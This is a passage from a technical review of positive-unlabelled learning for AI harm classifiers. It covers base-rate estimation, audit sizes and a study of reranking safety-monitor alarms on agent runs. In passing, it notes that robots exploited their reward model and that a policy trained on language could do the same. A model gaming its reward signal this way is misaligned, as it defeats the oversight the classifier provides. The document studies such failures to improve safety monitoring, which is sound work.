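4√(log(1/δ)/N) / ‖φ_old−φ₊‖

with probability at least 1−3δ, where N is the size of the smallest of the three samples. The bound assumes that π_old is exact, and it is very cautious. To guarantee an error below 0.005 with 95% probability, even the smallest sample would need at least 1.3 million items. Their proof does contain some good news for teams with few labels, since noise in the labelled positives enters with a weight of only |π_new−π_old|.

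They compared TCPU with two alternatives on 11 datasets. KM2-LS applies the KM2 estimator to the positives and the new pool, ignoring the old pool. DRPU, by Nakajima and Sugiyama, estimates the base rate from a learned density ratio. The table gives average absolute errors when the old and new datasets had 2,000 items each and a quarter of the old positives had labels. TCPU had to use an estimated π_old.

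| Dataset | Old and new base rate | TCPU | DRPU | KM2-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.130 | 0.263 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.169 | 0.062 |
| Fashion images | 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.084 | 0.042 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.058 | 0.083 | 0.695 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.666 |
| Fashion images | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.043 | 0.560 |

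TCPU's big advantage came when the base rate rose, as it would in the safe-labelled setting. When the base rate fell, as it should with labelled harm, TCPU was no better than KM2-LS, and its errors were 21% to 65% of the true value. The image tests did not include new base rates below 0.2.

DRPU had a different problem on small samples. On a diabetes dataset with π_old = 0.1, its estimates of new base rates of 0.2 and 0.4 were off by exactly 0.2 and 0.4, so it must have estimated zero every time.

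TCPU assumes pure label shift. To see what happens when that assumption fails, Mielniczuk and colleagues moved the new positives in a synthetic dataset. Small moves had little effect, but larger ones increased the error, especially when the positives moved towards the negatives. Training against a classifier is likely to move them in that direction. In the earlier example where training removed 57 of the 60 overt outputs, the true base rate was 0.043. TCPU estimates 0.025, which is closer than the ratio estimate of 0.005 but still much too low.

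Running TCPU often could also be slow, because it compares every pair of items. In one test it took 3 seconds for samples of 500 and 55 minutes for samples of 10,000. Mielniczuk and colleagues suggest comparing only a random selection of pairs to save time.

### Learning first and setting the threshold afterwards

Nakajima and Sugiyama keep the prior out of the training loss. DRPU learns the ratio r = p₊/p by minimising

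½Eₚ[r(x)²] − E₊[r(x)].

In the example the minimum is at the true ratios of 10, 2 and 0. The team then estimates the base rates and flags an output when π_old · r(x) is above

c₀ = cπ_old(1−π_new) / ((1−c)(1−π_old)π_new + cπ_old(1−π_new)),

where c = C₂/(C₁+C₂). When the base rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the costs are equal, c₀ rises from 0.5 to 0.917. The classifier itself stays the same. (Mielniczuk and colleagues print a version of this formula with the wrong numerator, (1−π_old)π_new, which would lower the threshold as harm becomes rarer.)

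DRPU estimates the base rates much as best-bin estimation does, so it also requires some outputs that are almost certainly harmful. If that condition fails, the threshold will be wrong but the learned ratio won't be, and the team can correct the threshold later without retraining. The team can also delete the labelled positives after training, as long as it keeps a record of the share that scored above each cutoff.

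A ratio learned on an early pool becomes harder to use as harm gets rarer. No output can have an r above 1/π_old, which is 10 here. The threshold on r rises toward that limit, from 9.17 at a new base rate of 1% to 9.985 at 0.017%, the rate of threatening content in OpenAI's prompts. At that lower rate, an error of 0.2% in r could change a decision. Retraining on a recent pool would spread the scores out again, since overt outputs have an r of 100 when the base rate is 1%.

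Nakajima and Sugiyama prove that the extra expected loss from mistakes is limited by the errors in r and the threshold, and that the threshold error is proportional to the errors in the two priors when these are small. Their bound for DRPU shrinks like n^(−1/4), while the corresponding bound for nnPU with a known prior and a suitable loss shrinks like n^(−1/2). Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for DRPU and 4 times as much for nnPU. Consistent with this, nnPU did better overall in their experiments on handwritten digits and photographs with the true prior and no shift.

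DRPU's training still depends partly on the prior, because the non-negative correction it uses to prevent overfitting needs a lower bound on the pool's base rate. A bound of 0.1 is fine at the start of the example but ten times too high when π_t reaches 0.01. A bound of zero is always valid but turns the correction off. The team can tune the bound on validation data without labelled negatives, because the uncorrected loss contains no prior.

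### Variational learning

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, avoid estimating the prior in another way. If s(x) is the right chance of harm for every output, then weighting the pool by s should reproduce the positives. Their method, VPU, measures the mismatch with the loss

log Eₚ[s(x)] − E₊[log s(x)].

Doubling every score leaves this loss unchanged, so the loss determines only the ratios between scores. Chen and colleagues fix the scale by assuming some outputs are certainly positive. They divide all scores by the highest one and flag anything above 0.5. In the example, this gives the correct scores of 1, 0.2 and 0.

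The average score over the pool is then 0.1, so the method still implicitly estimates the prior. This estimate is the maximum mixture proportion, so safe outputs that resemble harmful ones make it too high. Chen and colleagues prove that a small violation of their assumption raises the error rate only slightly. For instance, if the most suspicious outputs are harmful 99% of the time and the labels are representative, the error rate is at most one percentage point above the best possible. But a classifier that flags nothing also stays within that bound when only 1% of outputs are harmful.

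VPU cannot adjust when the classifier's next pool has a different base rate. Nakajima and Sugiyama tested this by training at one base rate and testing at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table gives the average percent accuracy over the four test sets. The nnPU version used an estimated prior.

| Dataset | Training base rate | nnPU | VPU | DRPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
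| Fashion images | 0.6 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 91.4 |
| Japanese characters | 0.4 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.4 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

On the photographs, VPU scored slightly higher than DRPU at a test base rate of 0.2 (91.9% against 91.6%) but much lower at 0.8 (82.9% against 92.5%).

DRPU also estimated the base rate well in these tests. When the true base rate was 0.2, its error on handwritten digits was 0.010. Mielniczuk and colleagues measured an error of 0.507 at the same new base rate when the old one was 0.1. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Nakajima and Sugiyama trained on 2,500 labelled positives and 50,000 unlabelled images, whereas Mielniczuk and colleagues had only about 65 labelled positives, which is closer to what a team with a few dozen confirmed harms would have.

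### Ranking objectives

A team that only wants the most suspicious outputs at the top of a list can train for the AUC. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows that the team can treat the whole pool as negative in training, just as it can when comparing classifiers. Hidden positives in the pool add comparisons between two positives, which average one half whatever the classifier does. This isn't true of all training losses. Such comparisons don't cancel under the squared loss used in *Semi-Supervised AUC Optimization based on Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017), so that method needs an estimated prior.

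*AUC Optimization from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets* (2023) doesn't need labelled positives. It learns from several pools if somebody can put them in order of their base rates, without knowing the values. Successive checkpoints might seem ideal for this, but the signal would be weak. A ranking with AUC A puts a random output from the early pool above one from the late pool with probability

½ + (π_old−π_new)(A−½).

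With base rates of 0.1 and 0.01, even a perfect ranking reaches only 54.5%. The method also assumes that only the base rate changes. If the later policy had a new style of refusal, the ranking could reflect that style instead of safety.

Some ranking objectives still need the base rate π, such as the partial AUC of Kumagai and colleagues, which counts only cutoffs with a low false positive rate. If the base rate has fallen to 0.01 and the team still uses 0.1, it will estimate a false positive rate of 9.6% for flagging both overt and ambiguous outputs, when the true rate is 17.8%.

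The base rate also matters again when a ranking is turned into penalties. If training always penalises the top 10% of outputs, at most a tenth of the penalties can be correct once the base rate is 1%. nnPU with a fixed prior of 0.1 has the same limit, π_t/π̂.

### How many outputs do reviewers have to read?

Reading a random sample of current outputs gives an estimate of π_t that doesn't depend on SCAR, irreducibility or label shift. For a 95% interval of plus or minus a fraction ε of the true rate, the team needs about

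n = 3.84(1−π) / (πε²)

labels. What matters is the number of harmful outputs in the sample, about 15 for ±50% and 95 for ±20%.

| True base rate | Labels for ±50% | Labels for ±20% | Labels with no harm found that show the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 860 | 29 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 96,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.017% | 90,000 | 565,000 | 17,600 |

The last column follows from the "rule of three". If n random outputs contain no harm, the base rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding no harm in 300 outputs therefore doesn't justify setting π̂ to zero.

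An audit with a ±50% margin of error is barely accurate enough for the standard PU risk, because the prior could be half the true value, the point at which a classifier trained with a symmetric loss stops flagging. If the error is at most 20%, the cutoff for flagging an output stays between a 42% and a 63% chance of harm. When reviewers find few harmful outputs, the interval also extends further above the estimate than below it. Finding 15 in 1,500, for example, gives an estimate of 1% and a range of roughly 0.56% to 1.6%. Since an underestimate can stop the classifier from flagging, a team might reasonably choose a prior above the middle of the range and accept some extra false alarms.

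In a July 2026 evaluation of its voice model GPT-Live-1, OpenAI reported a score of 0.97 on difficult synthetic prompts about sexual content, compared with 0.76 for its older voice mode. If the score is the share of replies that weren't unsafe, as in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 benchmarks, the unsafe share fell from 24% to 3%. Estimating a 3% rate to within 20% of its value would take about 3,100 labels. OpenAI warns that these figures are not a guide to production traffic, because the prompts target areas where it expected its models to do badly.

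Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, study a more representative source of outputs. They take conversations from an earlier model's deployment, with identifying details removed, and have the new model write the next reply. Reviewing a random sample of these replies would be a good way to estimate the base rate in use, which the threshold depends on. The subtraction would still need a sample from the replay buffer.

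### Reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers make mistakes, and false positives matter most when harm is rare. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly mark 1% of safe ones. At a true base rate of 1%, they would mark

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.89%

of the sample as harmful, nearly twice the true rate. A larger sample would not help. If the team knows both error rates, it can correct the result:

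π = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate),

where sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that reviewers recognise. Here the formula gives (0.0189−0.01)/(0.9−0.01) = 0.01. But if the false positive rate is really 1.5% and the team assumes 1%, the corrected estimate is about 1.6%.

It is usually better to have a second reviewer check every output that the first one marks as harmful, which adds only about 2% to the work. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the false positive rate falls to 0.01% and the sensitivity to 81%, for a measured rate of 0.82%. Dividing that by 0.81 gives an estimated base rate of 1.01%. But the mistakes probably won't be independent on ambiguous outputs, which will confuse both reviewers.

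### Reading more where harm is likely

The team can use fewer labels by dividing the pool into groups by classifier score, sampling each group separately and weighting the results by group size. In the late pool with π_t = 0.01, the 180 ambiguous outputs per thousand are the main source of uncertainty. If only those were uncertain, about 680 labels would be enough to estimate π_t to within ±20%, compared with 9,500 without grouping.

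That figure assumes that plainly safe outputs are never harmful, which an audit should check. Those outputs make up 81.4% of the pool, so limiting the possible harmful outputs among them to 0.2% of the pool takes about 1,200 labels with no harm found. The total is then around 1,900 labels, still a fifth of the number a simple random sample needs. The reduction depends on how well the scores separate harmful from safe outputs, so it would shrink if training produced new harm that the classifier scores as safe.

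### Confirmed safe outputs

An audit at a 1% base rate produces far more safe labels than harmful ones. In a sample of 1,500, about 1,485 outputs are safe, and they are a random sample of all the safe outputs. Xu and Denil propose, but do not test, a loss that includes such examples:

Eₚ[ℓ(g(x), +1)] + Eₚ[ℓ(g(x), −1)] − πE₊[ℓ(g(x), −1)] − (1−π)E₋[ℓ(g(x), +1)].

For a symmetric loss, the two pool terms add up to a constant, so the pool has no effect and the formula reduces to ordinary training on labelled positives and negatives.

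To keep some information from the pool, a team could instead estimate the loss on negatives in two ways and mix them. Give weight γ to the usual PU subtraction and 1−γ to the average over confirmed safe outputs. With a wrong prior, the total weight on misses becomes

π̂ + γ(π̂−π),

so the classifier fails only when π̂ is at or below πγ/(1+γ). That is π/2 for pure PU learning and π/3 for an equal mix. At γ = 0 there is no subtraction, and the prior serves only to set the threshold. The disadvantage of γ = 0 is that a few thousand safe labels may miss rare kinds of safe output that a large pool would contain.

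### A combined procedure

These methods can cover for one another's weaknesses. For a harm classifier in a training loop, a team could proceed as follows:

1. **Match the estimate to the buffer.** Send each new output to reviewers with a fixed probability as it enters the buffer. If batches draw evenly from the buffer, the reviewed outputs still in it are a random sample of the training pool, including its older outputs. For a buffer of 150,000, a probability of 1% gives 1,500 labels.
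2. **Audit.** Use those labels to calculate the buffer's base rate and its interval, correcting for reviewers' mistakes. A harmful output that reviewers find should stay in the pool when the team adds a copy to the positives. Otherwise the pool's base rate falls, as Wang and colleagues point out.
3. **Re-estimate between audits.** Run TCPU with the last audited pool as its source. The audit's error carries over in absolute terms, so an uncertainty of ±20% at 1% becomes about ±40% when the base rate has fallen to 0.5%. If the next audit disagrees with TCPU by more than the noise in both would explain, the kind of harm or of safe output has probably changed too.
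4. **Sweep π̂.** Train classifiers with priors from the bottom, middle and top of the interval, and compare their misses and false alarms on audited outputs that were not used in training. If the decisions hardly differ, a more precise audit isn't worth the money. In the example at π_t = 0.01, any prior between 0.005 and 0.225 gives the same decisions without the floor. Choose the final threshold from the costs and the base rate in deployment.
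5. **Refresh the positives.** Add the harmful outputs from the random audit to the labelled positives, and check whether the two groups look alike. Fifteen can be enough to reveal a large change. If 60% of harm were still overt, there would be almost no chance of finding one or fewer overt outputs among 15, but one is the expected number in the pool where training removed most overt harm.

As training succeeds and harm becomes rarer, each audit of the base rate needs more labels. Suppose the rate falls from 10% to 1.25%, and a new audit after each halving estimates it to within ±20% of its value. With simple random samples, this would take about 14,000 labels, more than half of them for the last audit.

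Researchers have tested parts of this procedure together, but apparently not all five steps while a policy was training. Nakajima and Sugiyama combined re-estimation with a new threshold, but on fixed image datasets. Xu and Denil compared several fixed values of π̂ inside a policy-training loop. Mielniczuk and colleagues measured how well TCPU estimates the base rate but did not train a classifier with the estimate.

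## What has been tried on language models and other generative models?

Most PU studies of generative models use a fixed pool, such as stored conversations, doctors' reports or a monitor's past alarms. The base rate therefore doesn't change during training, but it can still be far from the value used in the loss. An early study, *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), treated a language model's unlabeled answers as a mixture of truthful and invented ones. Later studies added labeled examples of one class, so they had to account for that class's share of the pool.

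### Sorting a safety monitor's alarms

Yan and colleagues' false-alarm auditor comes closest to a harm classifier in use. Its labelled positives are 40 safe agent runs that a monitor let through, and its unlabelled pool consists of runs that set off an alarm. It trains on 249 to 949 alarms, depending on the dataset and monitor. The test set has another 510 alarms across the four combinations of dataset and monitor, of which 239 are false. The monitors stay frozen, and nobody trains the agents on the results.

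The auditor leaves every alarm in force and only changes the order in which reviewers read them. It works in five steps:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish the 40 safe runs from the alarms. Its boundary separates what the monitor accepts from what it rejects, which is not the same as safe from unsafe.
2. For each safe run, find the nearest point on that boundary. This point stands in for a safe run that the monitor almost rejected. Average the scores of the run and its stand-in, with less weight on the stand-in if it is far from the original.
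3. Train a ranking model to score safe runs above alarms, but push down less on alarms that look like false ones. An assumed safe share of the pool limits the total amount of this protection.
4. Train three such models from different starting points and take each alarm's median rank. Then train a single final model to follow this order too.
5. Adjust the final model's order, using each alarm's similarity to groups of safe runs and comparisons between alarms. Make larger adjustments where the three models probably agree.

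The safe share in step 3 has the role of the assumed prior. To estimate it, Yan and colleagues look at the region where the scores from step 1 are most typical of safe runs. They divide the share of alarms in that region by the share of safe runs in it, which is the same kind of ratio as in best-bin estimation. Here the ratio equals

πκ + (1−π)δ,

where π is the true share of false alarms. κ is the chance that a false alarm falls into the region, divided by the same chance for a labelled safe run, and δ is the corresponding figure for genuine alarms. Under SCAR κ would be 1, so the ratio could not be lower than π. But the monitor accepted the labelled runs and rejected the false alarms, so κ may be close to zero. For this reason Yan and colleagues describe their estimate as the safe share that the labelled runs support, and don't claim that it is the false-alarm rate.

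The two numbers are indeed far apart:

| Dataset and monitor | Estimated safe share | False alarms in the test set | Highest share tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench, AgentDoG1.5 | 2.4% | 53.6% | 19% |
| ATBench, Granite Guardian | 2.4% | 57.9% | 19% |
| TraceSafe, AgentDoG | 1.0% | 45.4% | 8% |
| TraceSafe, StepGuard | 1.3% | 39.4% | 10% |

If the training alarms contain about as many false ones as the test alarms, the estimates are 22 to 45 times too low, and a false alarm would be at most 2% to 4% as likely as a labelled safe run to fall into the region.

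The last column comes from a test of wrong priors, in which Yan and colleagues multiplied the estimate by 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The auditor did best with the original estimate and only slightly worse with the others, so they call it robust. But even the highest value is less than half the true share in every row. With representative labels and a symmetric loss, nnPU would accept nothing at such a prior, though with these labels it can still accept the few alarms that most resemble the safe runs. The test therefore doesn't show how the auditor or nnPU would perform with the true share.

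### How much the new order helps reviewers

The main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), averaged over the four combinations. The auditor scored 0.6444, which is 5.27 to 16.98 percentage points higher than eight other PU methods. A random order would score about 0.49, the average share of false alarms. The table also shows how many false alarms reviewers would find in the top 5% and top 20% of the lists.

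| Order | AUPRC | False alarms in the first 27 | False alarms in the first 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 0.49 | 13 | 49 |
| Monitor's own scores | 0.53 | 12 | 50 |
| nnPU | 0.53 | 13 | 52 |
| Selected-at-random method of Bekker and Davis | 0.54 | 12 | 52 |
| One-class model trained on the 40 safe runs | 0.58 | 14 | 52 |
| Language model (7 billion parameters) as judge | 0.58 | 18 | 50 |
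| PULDA, the best of the eight PU methods | 0.59 | 17 | 53 |
| Yan and colleagues' auditor | 0.64 | 23 | 65 |

nnPU did no better than the monitor's own scores, and a model that ignored the pool altogether did better than nnPU. The very low prior may be part of the reason, since the nnPU result in the table uses the same estimated share.

Steps 2 and 3 raised the auditor's AUPRC from 0.584 to 0.604, step 4 raised it to 0.619 and step 5 to 0.644, so the auditor's advantage doesn't come mainly from its treatment of biased labels. More labels also helped, with the score rising from 0.593 with 10 safe runs to 0.665 with 80.

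Even the auditor's first 27 alarms include about four genuine ones, so a team could not simply dismiss whatever it ranks highest.

A larger test on a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, shows how much the base rate can change for the same monitor. The share of AgentDoG's alarms that were false was 45.4% on TraceSafe but only 8.8% on Agent-SafetyBench. For Granite Guardian, the share fell from 57.9% on ATBench to 26.1%. Among the 4,054 alarms in this test, the auditor found 94 false alarms in the top 5%, compared with 66 for PULDA. Each new batch of alarms needs its own fit, which took under three minutes on one graphics processor once the monitor's features were stored.

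### When the assumed share is wrong

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* treats an X-ray as a labeled positive if the doctor's report mentions a given finding, and as unlabeled if it doesn't. The method, PU-DPO, samples a report from the starting model and has another model write two versions, one with the finding and one without. It then trains the starting model with the PU risk, using that model's preference for the version with the finding as the score. Because the reports are sampled before this training, they don't reflect how the model changes during it.

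In the simulation described earlier, an assumed prior of 0.6 worked better than the true value of 0.5, while 0.4 was no better than ordinary DPO. The appendix therefore advises overestimating the prior rather than underestimating it, but the main text calls a low estimate the safe choice.

Whether the advice is good depends on how common the medical finding is. Raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the share of cases caught from 76% to 81%, but lowered the share of healthy images classified correctly from 95% to 93%. That is a good trade when half the images are positive. If the same rates held for a finding in 1% of images, 10,000 images would yield 5 more correct detections and 198 more false ones.

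According to the appendix, the result at 0.4 is poor because the loss turns into ordinary DPO as the prior approaches zero. This doesn't follow from the printed formula, which at a prior of zero would train the model never to mention the finding.

For real reports, the prior came either from best-bin estimation or from images radiologists had labelled. The best-bin estimates ranged from 8.7% to 16.9% on CheXpert, one of the two datasets. Both sources give the share of positives among reports that don't mention the finding, but the formula averages over all images and so requires the overall share. For example, in a test set of 500 studies, 104 (20.8%) showed fluid around the lungs, but only 20 of those were missing from the original labels, which is about 5% of the studies without a mention.

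A correct prior would not have solved every problem. For enlarged hearts, the labelled and hidden cases appeared to differ in a statistical test (p = 0.016), and the PU correction recovered no more omitted cases than ordinary DPO. For collapsed lung tissue, the test detected no difference, and the correction helped. Enlarged hearts were also the finding that doctors omitted most often. In a separate review, two radiologists found that the original reports had left out 14 of 32 enlarged hearts, compared with 16 of 142 cases of fluid.

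*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies PU learning to language models that judge which of two answers is better. The labelled positives are comparisons with a human verdict. The unlabelled pool contains comparisons with only the judge's verdict, which counts as positive if a human would agree with it. The answers come from stored datasets, and the judges' weights are not updated.

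The method represents each comparison by the difference between the two answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that a network computes from text). It matches an assumed share of the pool to human-approved comparisons whose differences point in similar directions, then reverses the judge's verdict on pool comparisons that match weakly. Zhang and colleagues set this share by measuring how often the judge agrees with held-out human verdicts, so it comes from a small audit rather than an estimate from positives and a pool.

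They also tried other values on a set where the judge was right 78.1% of the time. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Assumed share | Verdicts reversed | Agreement with humans afterwards | Reversals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 48.0% | 61.8% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 28.7% | 74.9% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 9.7% | 81.2% | 66% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 78.8% | about 85% |

The best value tested was 0.90, well above the true share. The true share would be best if the ranking were perfect, because the method would then reverse only the wrong verdicts. Reversing fewer verdicts works better when the ranking is imperfect, since each reversal helps only if the judge was more likely wrong than right.

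Zhang and colleagues prove that if the two classes are well separated and the assumed share is no higher than the true one, the matched verdicts, which the method keeps, are all correct. However, an assumed share that is too low still makes the method reverse many correct verdicts. The researchers describe the method as not very sensitive to moderate changes in the assumed share, but lowering it from 0.90 to 0.70 turned a gain of 3.1 points into a loss of 3.2.

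The choice of embeddings can matter more than the share. The method raised average agreement from 69.4% to 73.9% with the default embeddings, but with one alternative embedding model it reversed every verdict, and average agreement fell to 30.6%.

### Training a generator with positive-unlabeled data

*Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) uses the generator itself as the classifier. A diffusion model creates an image by gradually removing noise, which it learns to do by predicting the noise added to training images. The labelled positives are a small set of sensitive images, and the unlabelled pool is the ordinary training data, which also contains some sensitive images.

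Takahashi and colleagues treat exp(−ℓ) as the probability that an image is normal, where ℓ is the model's average squared error in predicting the noise for that image. They use this probability in the PU risk, with log loss and the non-negative correction. Training then makes the model good at denoising normal images and bad at denoising sensitive ones. In one demonstration, even digits were normal, odd digits were sensitive, and 10% of the pool was odd. The model generated some odd digits after ordinary training but only even ones after PU training.

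The sensitive share of the pool is a hyperparameter, which Takahashi and colleagues suggest estimating with existing PU methods. With log loss, the best score is s = π̂p₊/p, which gives a target error of ℓ = −log(1−s). In the running example, at the true prior of 0.1, the target error for overt outputs has no upper limit, so the model learns to avoid them. If the prior is set too low, at 0.05, the target error is only 0.69, and the model could keep some ability to produce them. This shows only the direction of the effect, because a real network can't choose its error separately for every image.

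Language-model developers usually train a separate reward model and then use it to train the policy. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with signals such as a user copying a response. Copied responses are the labeled positives, and the rest are unlabeled because users often like a response without copying it, and they copy factual answers more often than small talk.

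The method has no single class prior. It trains one model to predict whether the user likes a response and another to predict whether the user would act on it, then multiplies the two probabilities to get the chance that the user copies the response. This avoids assuming that every liked response is equally likely to be copied (SCAR). But the data determine only the product, so if users rarely copy some kind of response, they may dislike it, or they may like it but seldom copy it. The proof that the method is unbiased doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it assumes that the estimated probabilities are already correct.

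Wang and colleagues simulated the copying on datasets with known ratings. On a safety dataset, their reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 65% for nnPU and 55% when they treated every uncopied response as bad. Replacing the individual copying probabilities with a frozen estimate reduced the figure to 65%.

They then used the reward models to fine-tune two language models for safety. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.84 with the reward model that treated uncopied responses as bad and 0.93 with the new one. The best of the three other methods scored 0.91. These scores don't measure whether the policies also refused more harmless requests. The reward models learned from stored responses, not from the answers the policies produced during fine-tuning.

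### A pool from the model in training

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, use fresh outputs. For each prompt, a stronger teacher model supplies one answer, which is the labelled positive. The small student model then writes several answers that form the unlabeled pool, so the pool improves as the student does.

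The student scores its own answers with the teacher's answer in view. If r is an answer's score minus the teacher's, its weight is proportional to

σ(γr) · exp(r/τ),

where σ is the logistic function and γ and τ are constants. The weights for each prompt add up to one, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. On geometry problems, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against GPT-4o from 61% to 72%, according to a language-model judge.

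The method needs no class prior because it only compares answers to the same prompt. This would be a weakness for harm when every answer is bad. With γ = 1 and τ = 1.2, if one answer matches the teacher's and another scores one point lower, the better one gets 81% of the weight. If both scores drop by five points, the better one gets 86%. The student would learn to give the less harmful of two harmful answers, with no signal to avoid both. Kou and colleagues study answer quality, where this matters less.

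### The missing experiment

None of the studies covered here trains a language model against a PU harm classifier while retraining that classifier on the model's new outputs. The table compares the studies' data and priors.

| Study | Labelled positives | Pool | Source of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Safe runs that passed a monitor | The monitor's alarms | Ratio estimate |
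| *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* | X-rays with a finding in the report | Stored X-rays | Known in simulations; best-bin estimate or radiologists' labels for real reports |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human-approved comparisons | A judge's verdicts | Agreement on held-out human verdicts |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Sensitive images | Training images | Hyperparameter |
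| Wang and colleagues | Copied responses | Stored responses | No single prior |
| Kou and colleagues | Teacher's answers | Current student's answers | No prior |

Some of the results should carry over to a training loop. The estimates in the alarm study were low because of how the monitor selected the labels, not because the monitor was frozen. A team that labels only outputs its current classifier has accepted would probably get the same kind of underestimate. With a symmetric loss, the retrained classifier would then accept little except close copies of those outputs, and the policy would get less reward for new kinds of safe behaviour.

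Low priors hurt performance in the X-ray and judge experiments, which fits the algebra for a fixed pool. But positives made up at least half of both pools, so these results are more relevant to safe-labelled training than to the search for rare harmful outputs. The gains in ranking don't show that a fixed cutoff would give fair penalties.

The safety gains from better reward models are harder to extrapolate to language models. In Xu and Denil's experiments, robots learned to exploit their reward model in unfamiliar states, and a language model could do the same once its answers no longer resemble the stored answers.

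An experiment on the full problem could start from Wang and colleagues' safety fine-tuning. Researchers would retrain the classifier on the policy's latest answers at regular intervals, using a fixed prior in one run and a prior from random audits in another. At each interval, reviewers who don't see the classifier's scores would measure harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. The policy would need to give enough harmful answers on the benchmark at the start for reviewers to track the base rate as it falls.
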